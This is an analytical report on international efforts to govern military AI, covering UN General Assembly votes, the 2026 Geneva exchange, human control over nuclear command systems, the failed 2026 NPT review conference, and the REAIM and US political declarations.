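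The United States supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and opposed them in 2025 and 2026. Its vote on military AI also changed from yes to no between 2024 and 2025. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration was probably one reason for the shift on autonomous weapons, along with greater geopolitical tension and objections to the resolutions' text. The new administration's rejection of any UN control over AI would explain both reversals.

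India, a large military power, moved the other way. It opposed the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons but has not opposed the later ones, even though their wording on negotiations became stronger. In the full Assembly in December 2025, it either voted yes or did not take part. This did not necessarily mean that India supported a treaty, since in September 2026 it was still asking for more time to deliberate.

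### The Secretary-General's report

The Secretary-General's June 2025 report, requested by the 2024 resolution, covered military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Only 31 states, about a sixth of the UN's members, sent their views, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject, or less capacity to address it. The report is therefore a better guide to the range of opinions than to what most states think.

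Besides the dangers, states described benefits such as greater precision, fewer errors than humans make and better protection of civilians. Many wanted any rules to cover the use of AI rather than the technology itself, and to apply from design and procurement onwards. This addresses part of the difficulty the Disarmament Commission had, because states can agree on a rule about selecting targets without agreeing on which technologies are "emerging". States also listed eleven priorities for further talks, including common definitions, systems that directly support combat operations, the handling of data, and national regulation to make private companies comply with international law.

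In his own conclusions, the Secretary-General worried that AI could make it easier to fight in densely populated areas and that it was unclear how international law applies. He recommended that states take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The Assembly didn't create such a process in 2025, but it decided to hold the three-day exchange, which could be a first step towards one.

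### Who objected to the exchange, and why

The Dutch delegate presented the exchange to the First Committee in November 2025 as part of a gradual approach. The delegate said that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies, and that members should define the endpoint together. By then, 63 states had co-sponsored the draft.

Russia announced that it would vote against the draft and against eight of its paragraphs. It objected that the draft promoted "an exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use and on criteria not found in humanitarian law. It also considered the text too focused on risks, arguing that AI can reduce errors and miscalculation. Iran also objected to the term "responsible application", which it considered ambiguous and restrictive. It thought that saying international law fully applies to AI was premature,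 and it abstained on the text as a whole.

Mexico voted for the resolution but, like the draft's opponents, objected to the word "responsible". It abstained on some paragraphs, arguing that members had never agreed on what the word means and that the sponsors should not decide it in advance. The term comes from REAIM, the summits that the same two sponsors began, which supports Mexico's objection. Mexico also saw an imbalance between countries that already use military AI and those that don't, and it regretted the resistance to clear wording on human control. It feared that "responsible" would set a standard that made military AI respectable, while Russia criticised the word for almost the opposite reason, fearing new limits.

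States also disagreed over the resolution's references to human rights law. Humanitarian law generally lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers at any time, but human rights law allows lethal force only when it is strictly necessary. If human rights law also governs military AI, some attacks become harder to justify. India supported the resolution but abstained on the two paragraphs containing the references, because it accepts no human rights obligations in armed conflict. One state voted against each paragraph. It was presumably the United States, because the United States rejected the reference in its explanation of vote and Russia had announced that it would abstain on both paragraphs.

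In the full Assembly, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

### Three days in Geneva

The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that it was the first UN gathering of its kind and that the United States was among the countries that did not attend. Experts described systems that select targets automatically and others that recommend courses of action to commanders. One example was the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April.

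Many participants raised the same fears of escalation and hurried decisions that states had put to the Secretary-General, and also warned of unnecessary civilian deaths. The most far-reaching proposal was a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Other participants suggested a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, or only exchanges of information.

A ban on AI in targeting would go well beyond the CCW's elements on autonomous weapons, because it could forbid software that only suggests targets to an officer who then decides. Many armed forces would refuse to give up such software, and its defenders would argue that it can help officers avoid harming civilians. The voluntary pledge seems milder, but it raises a similar problem, because a government would have to say whether software that ranks possible targets takes part in the decision to kill. Exchanges of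 information avoid these questions, though governments could share very little.

The participants reached no agreement on these measures. Russia adamantly opposed anything binding, but it attended, and in 2025 it had sent the Secretary-General its views despite having voted against the resolution that requested them. Most participants thought further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

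The 2025 resolution also asked the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to send the First Committee a written factual summary of the exchange. Before the vote, Russia had complained that it was unclear what status the final report would have and how states would approve it. A factual summary avoids this problem because, like a chair's summary, it doesn't need the participants' approval.

### A complement or a rival to the CCW

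Russia's main argument on autonomous weapons is that the Assembly undermines the CCW. In 2023 it called the CCW's expert group the sole ideal forum, saying the group includes the key states in the field and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. Russia said that taking the subject elsewhere would fragment the discussion. The United States had a similar worry at the time and said it would not support a parallel process, but it voted for the resolution. Evidently it did not yet see the Secretary-General's report as a threat to the CCW.

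The sponsors answered partly in the text of the 2025 resolution, which praises the expert group's progress, calls on the CCW's parties to complete the group's work and encourages more states to join the convention. It also refers to "ensuring complementarity" between the talks on autonomous weapons and those on military AI. Austria and its co-sponsors chose not to ask the Assembly to start its own negotiations.

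The CCW also does not cover some subjects well. Its discussions concentrate on humanitarian law, whereas at the New York talks in May 2025 states could also discuss police use of autonomous weapons and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Every UN member has a mission in New York, but some have none in Geneva, and at least 65 UN members are outside the CCW. Russia dismissed the New York talks as a repetition of well-known positions by a limited number of states. Bruun and colleagues count 96 participating states, about half of the UN's membership.

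There is little sign so far that the resolutions have harmed the CCW. The expert group agreed on its elements in September 2026, after three years of parallel activity in New York. If anything, the CCW influenced the Assembly's work. Bruun and colleagues observe that the group's mandate made states cautious in other forums, and the Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons scheduled no new meeting. Most states still regarded the CCW as the best place for the subject, at least for now.

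Russia preferred to discuss military AI in general at the Disarmament Commission, arguing in November 2025 that the Commission could hold the same exchange at no additional cost. Belarus also called the Commission an appropriate forum. Russia's objection was reasonable, since the UN was short of money and the Commission had a suitable agenda item. But if the Assembly had followed Russia's advice, the American objection in April 2026 might have left states with no UN meeting on military AI that year.

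Russia could block any result in either of its two preferred forums. Its argument could still be right, since powerful states may well take part more readily where nobody can outvote them. But the United States did not take part in the Commission's discussion, even though it could have blocked any result there.

### What a large majority is worth

The October 2026 vote did not achieve its immediate purpose. According to Stop Killer Robots, campaigners had urged states to use the First Committee to declare their intention to start negotiations, and 163 states called for negotiations. A month later, the CCW's parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. Russia and the United States had voted against the resolution, and losing the vote did not change either country's position.

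The votes did have smaller effects. They produced two reports and two meetings that opponents could not prevent, and they made governments explain their positions. Drafters of the next text now know that India will object to including human rights law and that Mexico wants a definition of "responsible", so they can try to address these concerns before the vote.

The majority also includes states with advanced weapons. Britain, France, Germany, Poland, Singapore, Türkiye and Ukraine co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on military AI, although Poland and Türkiye abstained on the autonomous weapons text that year. Several of these countries build or use military drones in large numbers. If they agreed on how to test AI systems, or on who is responsible for mistakes, manufacturers would have a good reason to follow those rules.

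But they have not agreed on anything of the kind, and they may not want to accept strict limits while Russia and the United States refuse. Governments in eastern Europe have particular reason to hesitate, as their withdrawal from the landmine treaty suggests. The American absence also limits what other states can learn about Maven beyond what they have read, because only the United States can tell them how its officers check the system's suggestions. The United States said in 2025 that it would welcome such discussions outside the UN.

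The American position could change again, as it did in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the new vote to President Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI, which a later administration might not share. In the meantime, the majority can easily keep the subject on the agenda.

The majority is also large partly because the resolutions call for little. Egypt belongs to the core group behind the military AI text and voted for it, but wanted stronger language on human control and more attention to risks than to opportunities. If the sponsors made the changes Egypt and Mexico want, they could lose the support of governments that are comfortable with little more than further talks. France and Britain co-sponsored the military AI resolution, but on the same day they voted against a firmer text on AI in nuclear command.

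## Human control over nuclear weapons

The December 2025 resolution on nuclear command is based on one of the least controversial ideas in the debate on military AI, that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Britain, China, France and the United States had each made a similar commitment before the vote, but Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution and China abstained. The same idea appeared in the first draft at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which ended in May with no agreed text.

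### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of sensors, computers, procedures and people that a government uses to watch for an attack, choose a response and send orders to its forces. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) defines AI in this setting as software that has learned from large amounts of data, rather than software that follows rules a programmer wrote.

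Suppose a satellite detects several bright heat sources. One AI model classifies them as missiles, another estimates where they will land and how many minutes remain, and a third ranks the possible responses. The president chooses a nuclear strike from the list, and the communications system passes her order to crews in silos and submarines. A human made the decision to launch, but she had only minutes to check the first model's classification, and if it was wrong, she has responded to an attack that never happened.

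In 1983, a Soviet warning system that did not use AI mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. A promise that humans will make the launch decision covers only that final step, so it does not require a human to check whether a warning is real, as Petrov did.

Mennesson and Harjani give several reasons to worry about the earlier stages. Developers have little data for training or testing such models, so software that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could tamper with the training data so that a model ignores particular threats, possibly without anyone noticing until it mattered. Operators under pressure may also be prone to automation bias.

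Better software could equally have recognised the sunlight for what it was. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) describes many of the risks and benefits as heavily interconnected. For example, faster analysis could give a president more time to think, or it could lead her staff to expect an answer sooner.

### What governments have promised

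In the best-known statement, made on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the narrowest version of the commitment, because it leaves out the warning system, the ranking of options and the transmission of orders.

The United States, Britain and France have made a broader pledge. They included it in a joint paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, and that year's American Nuclear Posture Review also promised to keep a human "in the loop". They repeated the pledge in October 2025 in an *Explanation of vote* (2025) that France delivered for all three, committing themselves to human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. This covers early warning and advice ("informing") as well as the transmission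 of orders ("executing"), but each government can judge which actions are "critical". The Trump administration joined the 2025 statement, so the American pledge has survived a change of government.

Speaking for India in the First Committee in October 2026, the member of parliament Manish Tewari said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

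Russia made no such promise when it explained its vote on the 2025 resolution. It argued that states share no definition of AI or human control, and that any commitment without one would be "speculative in nature", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The table compares these positions with what the General Assembly demanded.

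| Who | Wording | What it covers | Vote in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision | Against; abstained |
| United States, Britain and France | "human control and involvement" for all "critical" actions | Advice, decision and execution, where critical | All against |
| India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | The decision | Abstained |
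| Russia | Commitments would be "speculative" without agreed definitions | Nothing yet | Against |
| General Assembly | "human control and oversight" over "command, control and communications systems" | The whole system | Adopted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions |

### The resolution and the votes against it

Mexico led the resolution. Its original co-sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the library record of the draft, the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it, as did four nuclear powers in the table. Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

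The text, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight, which is stronger language than its usual "calls upon", though no more binding. In the second, it urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this control into practice and to affirm that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. In the third, it stresses the need for states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing forums. In the fourth, it puts the subject on the agenda for 2026.

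In the preamble, the Assembly also took note of two existing pledges, one by China and the United States and the other by France and Britain. The sponsors had evidently tried to build on these commitments.

The only reason France, Britain and the United States gave for voting no was that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. This is a fair description of the text. The Assembly mentions opportunities once, in the preamble, referring to AI that helps verify disarmament or make it more transparent. It adds that AI applications related to nuclear weapons should help reduce risk, but does not acknowledge that AI might improve early warning or catch a false alarm.

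But other countries had the same complaint and voted differently. Australia would have liked more balance but voted yes because it thought the resolution sent "an important demand signal" about human control. Switzerland also voted yes, although it thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities. So the complaint about missing benefits probably doesn't explain the three votes against by itself, and other differences between the pledge and the resolution may have mattered more.

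The three countries promised human control over critical actions, whereas the Assembly demanded it over entire systems, whether or not they use AI. In such systems, a communications network may automatically route a message around a damaged relay, and warning software may automatically discard sensor noise. The Assembly did not say what "control and oversight" requires in these cases. If a person must approve each such step, a modern network could hardly comply. If people need only supervise the system and be able to intervene, the three governments may comply already. Russia's point about definitions therefore has some merit, though it applies less to the launch decision, where "a human decides" is reasonably clear.

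The request to publish policies also goes further than the pledge. A government that describes exactly where humans intervene may show an adversary where to interfere. The sponsors anticipated this, since they asked states only to inform others "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security". According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan still objected that nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage these systems and what they disclose. Pakistan also thought the resolution was too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems.

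**Disarmament.** The first three operative paragraphs each contain the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". This was probably not a serious obstacle for France, Britain and the United States, which said in the same statement that they shared the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. At the 2010 NPT review conference, they had also accepted that total elimination is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war.

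The sponsors' identity may have mattered more, because all six original sponsors belong to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the three powers reject. In their joint statement, the three complained about references to that treaty in four other drafts. Mexico's text contains no such references, but it suggests further work in "meetings of parties to relevant treaties", which members of the ban treaty could take to include their own.

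Russia wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject first, as part of wider talks on strategic stability, and called Mexico's initiative premature. Those states run the systems, and no rule will work without them. But everyone else would suffer from a mistaken launch, and the talks Russia preferred were barely under way. The United States complained in the same committee that Russia and China had not engaged in meaningful arms control.

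The US vote was consistent with the country's general opposition to UN involvement in governing AI. That cannot explain the French and British votes, since both countries co-sponsored the broader resolution on military AI in the same session. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create, which seems the most plausible explanation for France and Britain. A government can interpret its own pledge as it likes, but once it has voted for a demand by the Assembly, other states can ask every year whether it is complying. However, neither country gave this reason or said what wording it could have supported.

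China abstained, though Mennesson and Harjani describe its reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. On 30 October, Israel and North Korea explained their votes on other nuclear drafts but did not mention this one.

### The sponsors' case and the follow-up

The First Committee's rules bar sponsors from explaining their votes on their own drafts, so Mexico made its case when it introduced the text, the day before the vote. It had consulted other delegations since July and told them, "This is your text." It pointed out that the resolution created no new process and cost nothing. Both points seem aimed at governments that dislike new UN bodies.

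After the vote, Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up a considerable part of the draft's ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland praised the revisions for making the text more focused and balanced, and Japan also valued them. The concessions did not win over any nuclear power, but they may have helped with governments in the middle.

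It is unclear whether a narrower resolution would have done better. Mexico could have copied the American and Chinese sentence into the first paragraph and left out everything else. The United States would then have had to vote against its own words or accept that the UN may discuss them. But many of the 118 supporters wanted the resolution to cover the earlier stages of the chain, and Petrov's case illustrates why that was reasonable.

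The resolution led to less work than the one on military AI in general, because the Assembly did not request a report or a meeting. Klare reports that many participants in the Geneva exchanges in June 2026 stressed that humans must make decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In October, India made its statement in the First Committee. It is unclear whether members voted on a new text that autumn.

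In December 2026 the parties to the ban treaty, none of which had nuclear weapons, took up the idea at their first review conference. According to Head Topics' *UN nuclear ban conference urges human control of weapons*, the 75 parties warned that AI in command and early warning systems could raise the risks and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

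### What the 2026 NPT conference had on AI

The NPT conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, could have produced a recommendation with more weight. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States all belong to the treaty, so a final document adopted by consensus would have had the agreement of all five.

The initial draft by the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to measures to reduce the risks from emerging technologies, including "interference in communications and command and control". Both references had disappeared by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Negotiators had therefore removed the language on human control before the conference failed.

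It is unclear who asked for the deletion. Russia is an obvious candidate because it had opposed any declaration on the subject in October. But the phrase "human control over nuclear weapons" was also broader than the American and Chinese understanding, so another government may have objected to its scope. The president may also have cut it to shorten the text.

On technology, the fourth revision still called for more dialogue and voluntary measures against miscalculation, and it mentioned discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. France, Britain and the United States had found a reference to benefits missing from Mexico's resolution. The American delegate said on the last day that his country had been prepared to join consensus on this version. At least one government that had voted against the Assembly's demand could therefore accept a mild recommendation to discuss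 AI.

That recommendation was lost because of Iran. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, and on the first morning of the conference the American delegation objected to Iran's election as a vice-president. According to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), the delegation apparently considered demanding a vote, which could have stopped the conference before it began, but only dissociated itself from the election.

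By the end, the president had reduced long passages on Iran's nuclear programme to a single paragraph in square brackets, which said Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. The United States considered such language justified because Iran had denied access to inspectors and enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran replied that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked it and were now using the conference to distort the facts. It also accused the United States, Britain and France of violating the treaty by keeping their arsenals.

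The parties could not settle this dispute, and the president never put the document forward for adoption. No delegation therefore had to object formally to the final text or to the passage on technology. The closing speeches were about Iran, Ukraine, North Korea and the arsenals of the nuclear powers.

### How a paragraph disappears with its package

Negotiators at such conferences adopt the whole package or none of it, as in the CCW's expert group. Each added paragraph is another possible reason for a government to refuse. If a draft has 40 paragraphs, and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of being acceptable to every party, the whole draft has only about a 45 per cent chance of adoption. Even a paragraph on AI that every party accepts would then probably fail, because at least one party would probably object to another paragraph.

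The odds of agreement also depend on the trades negotiators make. A nuclear power may accept a paragraph on human control that it finds intrusive if other states accept stronger wording on inspections. Such bargains can make a package easier to adopt than its paragraphs would be separately, but they also make it hard to save the rest if one part is dropped. Without the paragraph on inspections, the nuclear power loses its reason for accepting the one on human control.

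On the last day, the United States tried to salvage part of the draft by proposing to adopt seven paragraphs on strengthening the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but China replied that choosing one part of the package was "not feasible", and Russia also rejected the idea, so the president concluded that there was no consensus. Adopting the seven paragraphs would not have saved the passage on technology, because they were procedural.

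China may have had reasons other than obstruction for refusing. The treaty combines disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and states that care most about one of these fear that other states will get what they want and leave. If the parties had adopted only the paragraphs on risk reduction, for instance, states without nuclear weapons might have complained that the nuclear powers had gained credit for safer arsenals without promising to reduce them.

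States can adopt separate decisions if they plan for them. In 1995 the NPT's parties adopted three decisions and a resolution on the Middle East, even though they failed to agree on a joint assessment of how the treaty had worked. They could in principle adopt a short decision on human control in the same way, despite disagreeing about Iran. Its supporters would need to separate it from the other issues before governments began using it in their bargaining, and they would still need every party's consent.

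In the First Committee, members vote on each draft separately, so a dispute about Iran could not have defeated Mexico's resolution. But Mexico had no way to penalize a nuclear power for rejecting it. At the NPT conference, a nuclear power that blocked a package would also have lost the paragraphs it wanted, which gave it a reason to tolerate some it disliked.

The conference never adopted the passage on technology, so diplomats cannot cite it as agreed language. At most, they can point to the United States' statement that it would have accepted the fourth revision, which no longer mentioned human control. The next NPT review conference is due in 2031.

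## Political declarations on responsible military AI

At the 2026 NPT conference, a dispute over Iran kept states from adopting a passage on technology that no delegation had formally opposed. A political declaration can't fail this way, because a host government consults others, drafts a text and invites states to endorse it, and a state that dislikes the text can only decline to sign. But the governments whose conduct matters most can stay away with few consequences.

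The Netherlands and South Korea have used this method for the REAIM summits since 2023, and the United States used it for a declaration of its own. The REAIM texts became more specific each time. At the third summit, in February 2026, far fewer states signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The evidence that this happened because the hosts asked for too much is weaker than it looks.

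### From The Hague to A Coruña

About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, research institutes and civil society met in The Hague in February 2023 (Government of the Netherlands, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action*, 2023). The resulting Call to Action has 25 points, and in about half of them the endorsers "recognise" something or "invite" others to act. The closest they come to a promise is that they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable". They also warn that an army may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly, but may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI without enough testing.

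RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought inviting states to cooperate might be too weak. It suggested urging supporters to draw up national or regional roadmaps, which governments could have followed up on at the next summit.

The next text, a 20-point Blueprint for Action that states endorsed in Seoul in September 2024, contained no such roadmaps. The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reproduces it. The states named the uses that deserved most attention, including AI-enabled weapons and software that supports decisions in combat, and adopted the American, British and French formula on human control over nuclear weapons almost word for word. But they committed only to further discussion on testing. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) criticises the Blueprint for giving no guidance on how to carry it out and committing no resources.

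Spain, the third host, wanted to turn the agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*. The resulting document, REAIM (2026)'s Pathways to Action, has 28 numbered paragraphs, 21 of which contain recommendations, though press reports referred to 20 principles. The table shows how the wording on five subjects changed.

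| Subject | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Work to ensure that humans remain accountable | Accountability can never pass to machines | Accountability for acts and omissions, with clear chains of command |
| Testing | Acknowledge the danger of too little testing | Discuss testing protocols | Write testing into procurement and tie each system to the uses it was tested for |
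| Training | Personnel should understand AI systems | Personnel should also be able to explain and trace outputs | A structured training phase before operational use |
| Sharing information | Exchange good practices | Exchange good practices and build confidence | Share policies and review methods, "where consistent with national security" |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control over critical actions | Nothing |

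### One system under the 2026 text

If an army buys software that picks out possible targets in drone footage, the government should consider assessing its legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deploying it, and should update the assessment as conditions change. It should also test the software and tie it to the uses the tests were meant for. If the army tested it on tanks in open country, it would need new tests before using it in a city. Tying software to its tested uses may be the most useful recommendation in the text, because good results in one setting are weak evidence of how the software will perform in another.

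Operators and their commanders should then learn in training what the software cannot do. The army should specify who is responsible for each decision and keep records, so that investigators can reconstruct what the software showed and what the officer did if a strike hits the wrong vehicle. The government could not blame the software, because the endorsers placed responsibility on "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms)".

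The recommendations vary in strength. States are to "ensure" accountability, "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails, but only to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command. A government that considered a risk assessment but decided not to carry one out could still claim to have followed the recommendation.

Governments that disagree about human involvement can endorse the same wording on it. Under the text, decision-support software should support human judgement, not replace it, and the degree of human involvement should fit the context. Spain and the Netherlands both endorsed this. Spain's chief of defence staff, Teodoro López Calderón, told the summit that a "human in the loop" was a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement (speech printed in Revista Española de Defensa, *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace*, 2026). Jeroen van der Vlugt,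 the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, called the same rule outdated and said it no longer held even for conventional weapons (reported in Ermert, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The 2026 text is firmer on record-keeping than the elements on autonomous weapons that the CCW's expert group adopted seven months later. That group dropped traceability and explainability because it needed every state's consent. In A Coruña, a government that disliked these terms could decline to sign the text.

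Under the 2026 text, states should share information on their policies, oversight arrangements and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, "where consistent with national security". Suppose an army's software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and a neighbouring country asks how the army had checked the software. The army could send a general description of its review procedure. It could also refuse, arguing that the description would help an enemy deceive the software, and nobody else would be entitled to check that claim.

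Sharing was already voluntary and "as appropriate", so governments hardly need the exception to avoid a duty to share. Its main effect is to give them a respectable reason to refuse. The clause also doesn't mention test results or accident reports, from which a neighbouring state would learn most, although another clause encourages states to exchange "lessons learned". Armed forces have good reason to be cautious, since an enemy who knows where a system fails can exploit it. But the same knowledge would help other armies avoid the failure, so the exception is likely to block some of the most useful exchanges.

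### What the 2026 text left out

The 2026 text omits the Seoul sentence on nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states would not accept conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This explains well why the text does not propose a binding agreement on human control, which an expert commission created after the first summit had recommended. But it does not explain why the milder Seoul sentence was left out, because Britain, France and the United States had repeated the same wording at the UN a few months earlier.

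The commission had also recommended a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, but the text includes neither. RSIS suspects that states were wary of the cost of new bodies.

### Who signed which text

Sources disagree about the number of endorsers in The Hague. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. The hosts had not invited Russia, according to TechSpot's *Over 60 nations agree address concerns over AI*. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), spoke of more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*.

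The 2024 Seoul summit drew representatives from more than 90 states, and its blueprint for military AI use had 61 endorsers, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that the United States endorsed the blueprint and China did not.

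At the A Coruña meeting, 35 of the 85 attending states signed the declaration on the closing day, 5 February 2026, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. RSIS counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and a later, undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
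|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | Over 50, or over 60 by the host's count | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

Support fell by more than 40 per cent between Seoul and the closing day in A Coruña, but by only about a quarter counting later signatures. Some governments probably needed more time to get approval at home.

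### Why fewer states signed in 2026

Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her explanation is consistent with the most specific text getting the fewest signatures. But the Blueprint was also more specific than the Call to Action and got about as many. Ukraine, which is at war, and Finland, which borders Russia, both signed the 2026 text, so even governments with urgent military needs could accept its recommendations. More than 50 states had also endorsed the American declaration, whose wording on testing and training is at least as firm.

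Several attendees told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign anything. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that governments unsure of their standing with the great powers avoid statements those powers might oppose.

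The list of endorsers gives this explanation some support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, which all rely on American protection against Russia, are not on it. Yet Bruun and colleagues record that all five co-sponsored the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that every EU member endorsed the American declaration. If that is right, these five did too, so the content of the 2026 text was probably not their main objection. But 24 of NATO's 32 members signed, including Denmark, to which Greenland belongs. Transatlantic tension also seems a poor explanation for the absence of Brunei, which had endorsed the Blueprint.

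The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear being more restricted than their adversaries. He concluded that rapid progress in Russia and China made work on responsible use more urgent, and the Netherlands signed.

The United States and China were already rivals when both signed in 2023, so rivalry alone doesn't explain why they changed their minds. In the United States, the government had changed since then. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Grantland and colleagues quote, the Trump administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations or cultural agendas at odds with American values. An administration with this view might have declined a vague text as readily as a specific one.

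China's reasons are less obvious. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites an analyst, Jin, who points to China's doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use" and its fear of entrenching Western dominance in the technology. The objection to vague terms is hard to reconcile with China's signing of the vaguest of the three texts. The fear of Western dominance is more plausible. As the recommendations become more detailed, they may look increasingly like a description of what Western armed forces already do.

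Governments may have tired of signing declarations on military AI without losing interest in the subject. The A Coruña summit produced the third such text in three years and took place months later than planned. In RSIS's view, the process lost some momentum in the meantime. Attendance fell from around 2,000 people at each of the earlier summits to just over 1,000. But 85 delegations still came, and two months earlier 167 states had voted for the General Assembly's resolution on military AI.

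These explanations overlap, and few governments have given their reasons in public. The American refusal accounts for only one of the net 16 signatures lost since Seoul, and China had already declined to sign in 2024. A softer text might have kept a few smaller states, but there is little sign that it would have brought back the United States or China. The specific wording therefore probably lost the hosts less support than the total of 35 signatories suggests.

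### The American declaration of 2023

The United States launched its own declaration on the last day of the summit in The Hague. Grantland and colleagues report that the United States wanted to define irresponsible behaviour in far more detail than the Call to Action did. The November 2023 version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, contains ten measures, most of which begin with "States should ensure".

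Several measures resemble what REAIM recommended in 2026, including rigorous testing within well-defined uses and training against automation bias. Others are more specific. Senior officials should oversee applications with serious consequences, and a state's own defence staff should be able to audit the data and design behind a system. States should check that critical safety features have not deteriorated in systems that keep learning after deployment, and should be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways.

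The endorsers also pledged that they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. This is firmer than an invitation, though each government decides what information is appropriate. Steene and Jenks write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration creates no new legal obligations. Steene helped develop the declaration, and he and Jenks present it as the "beginning of a process".

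The declaration gained support quickly at first. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported that it had 32 endorsers by 1 November 2023 and 47 by 22 November. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives 54 for March 2024, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan but not China.

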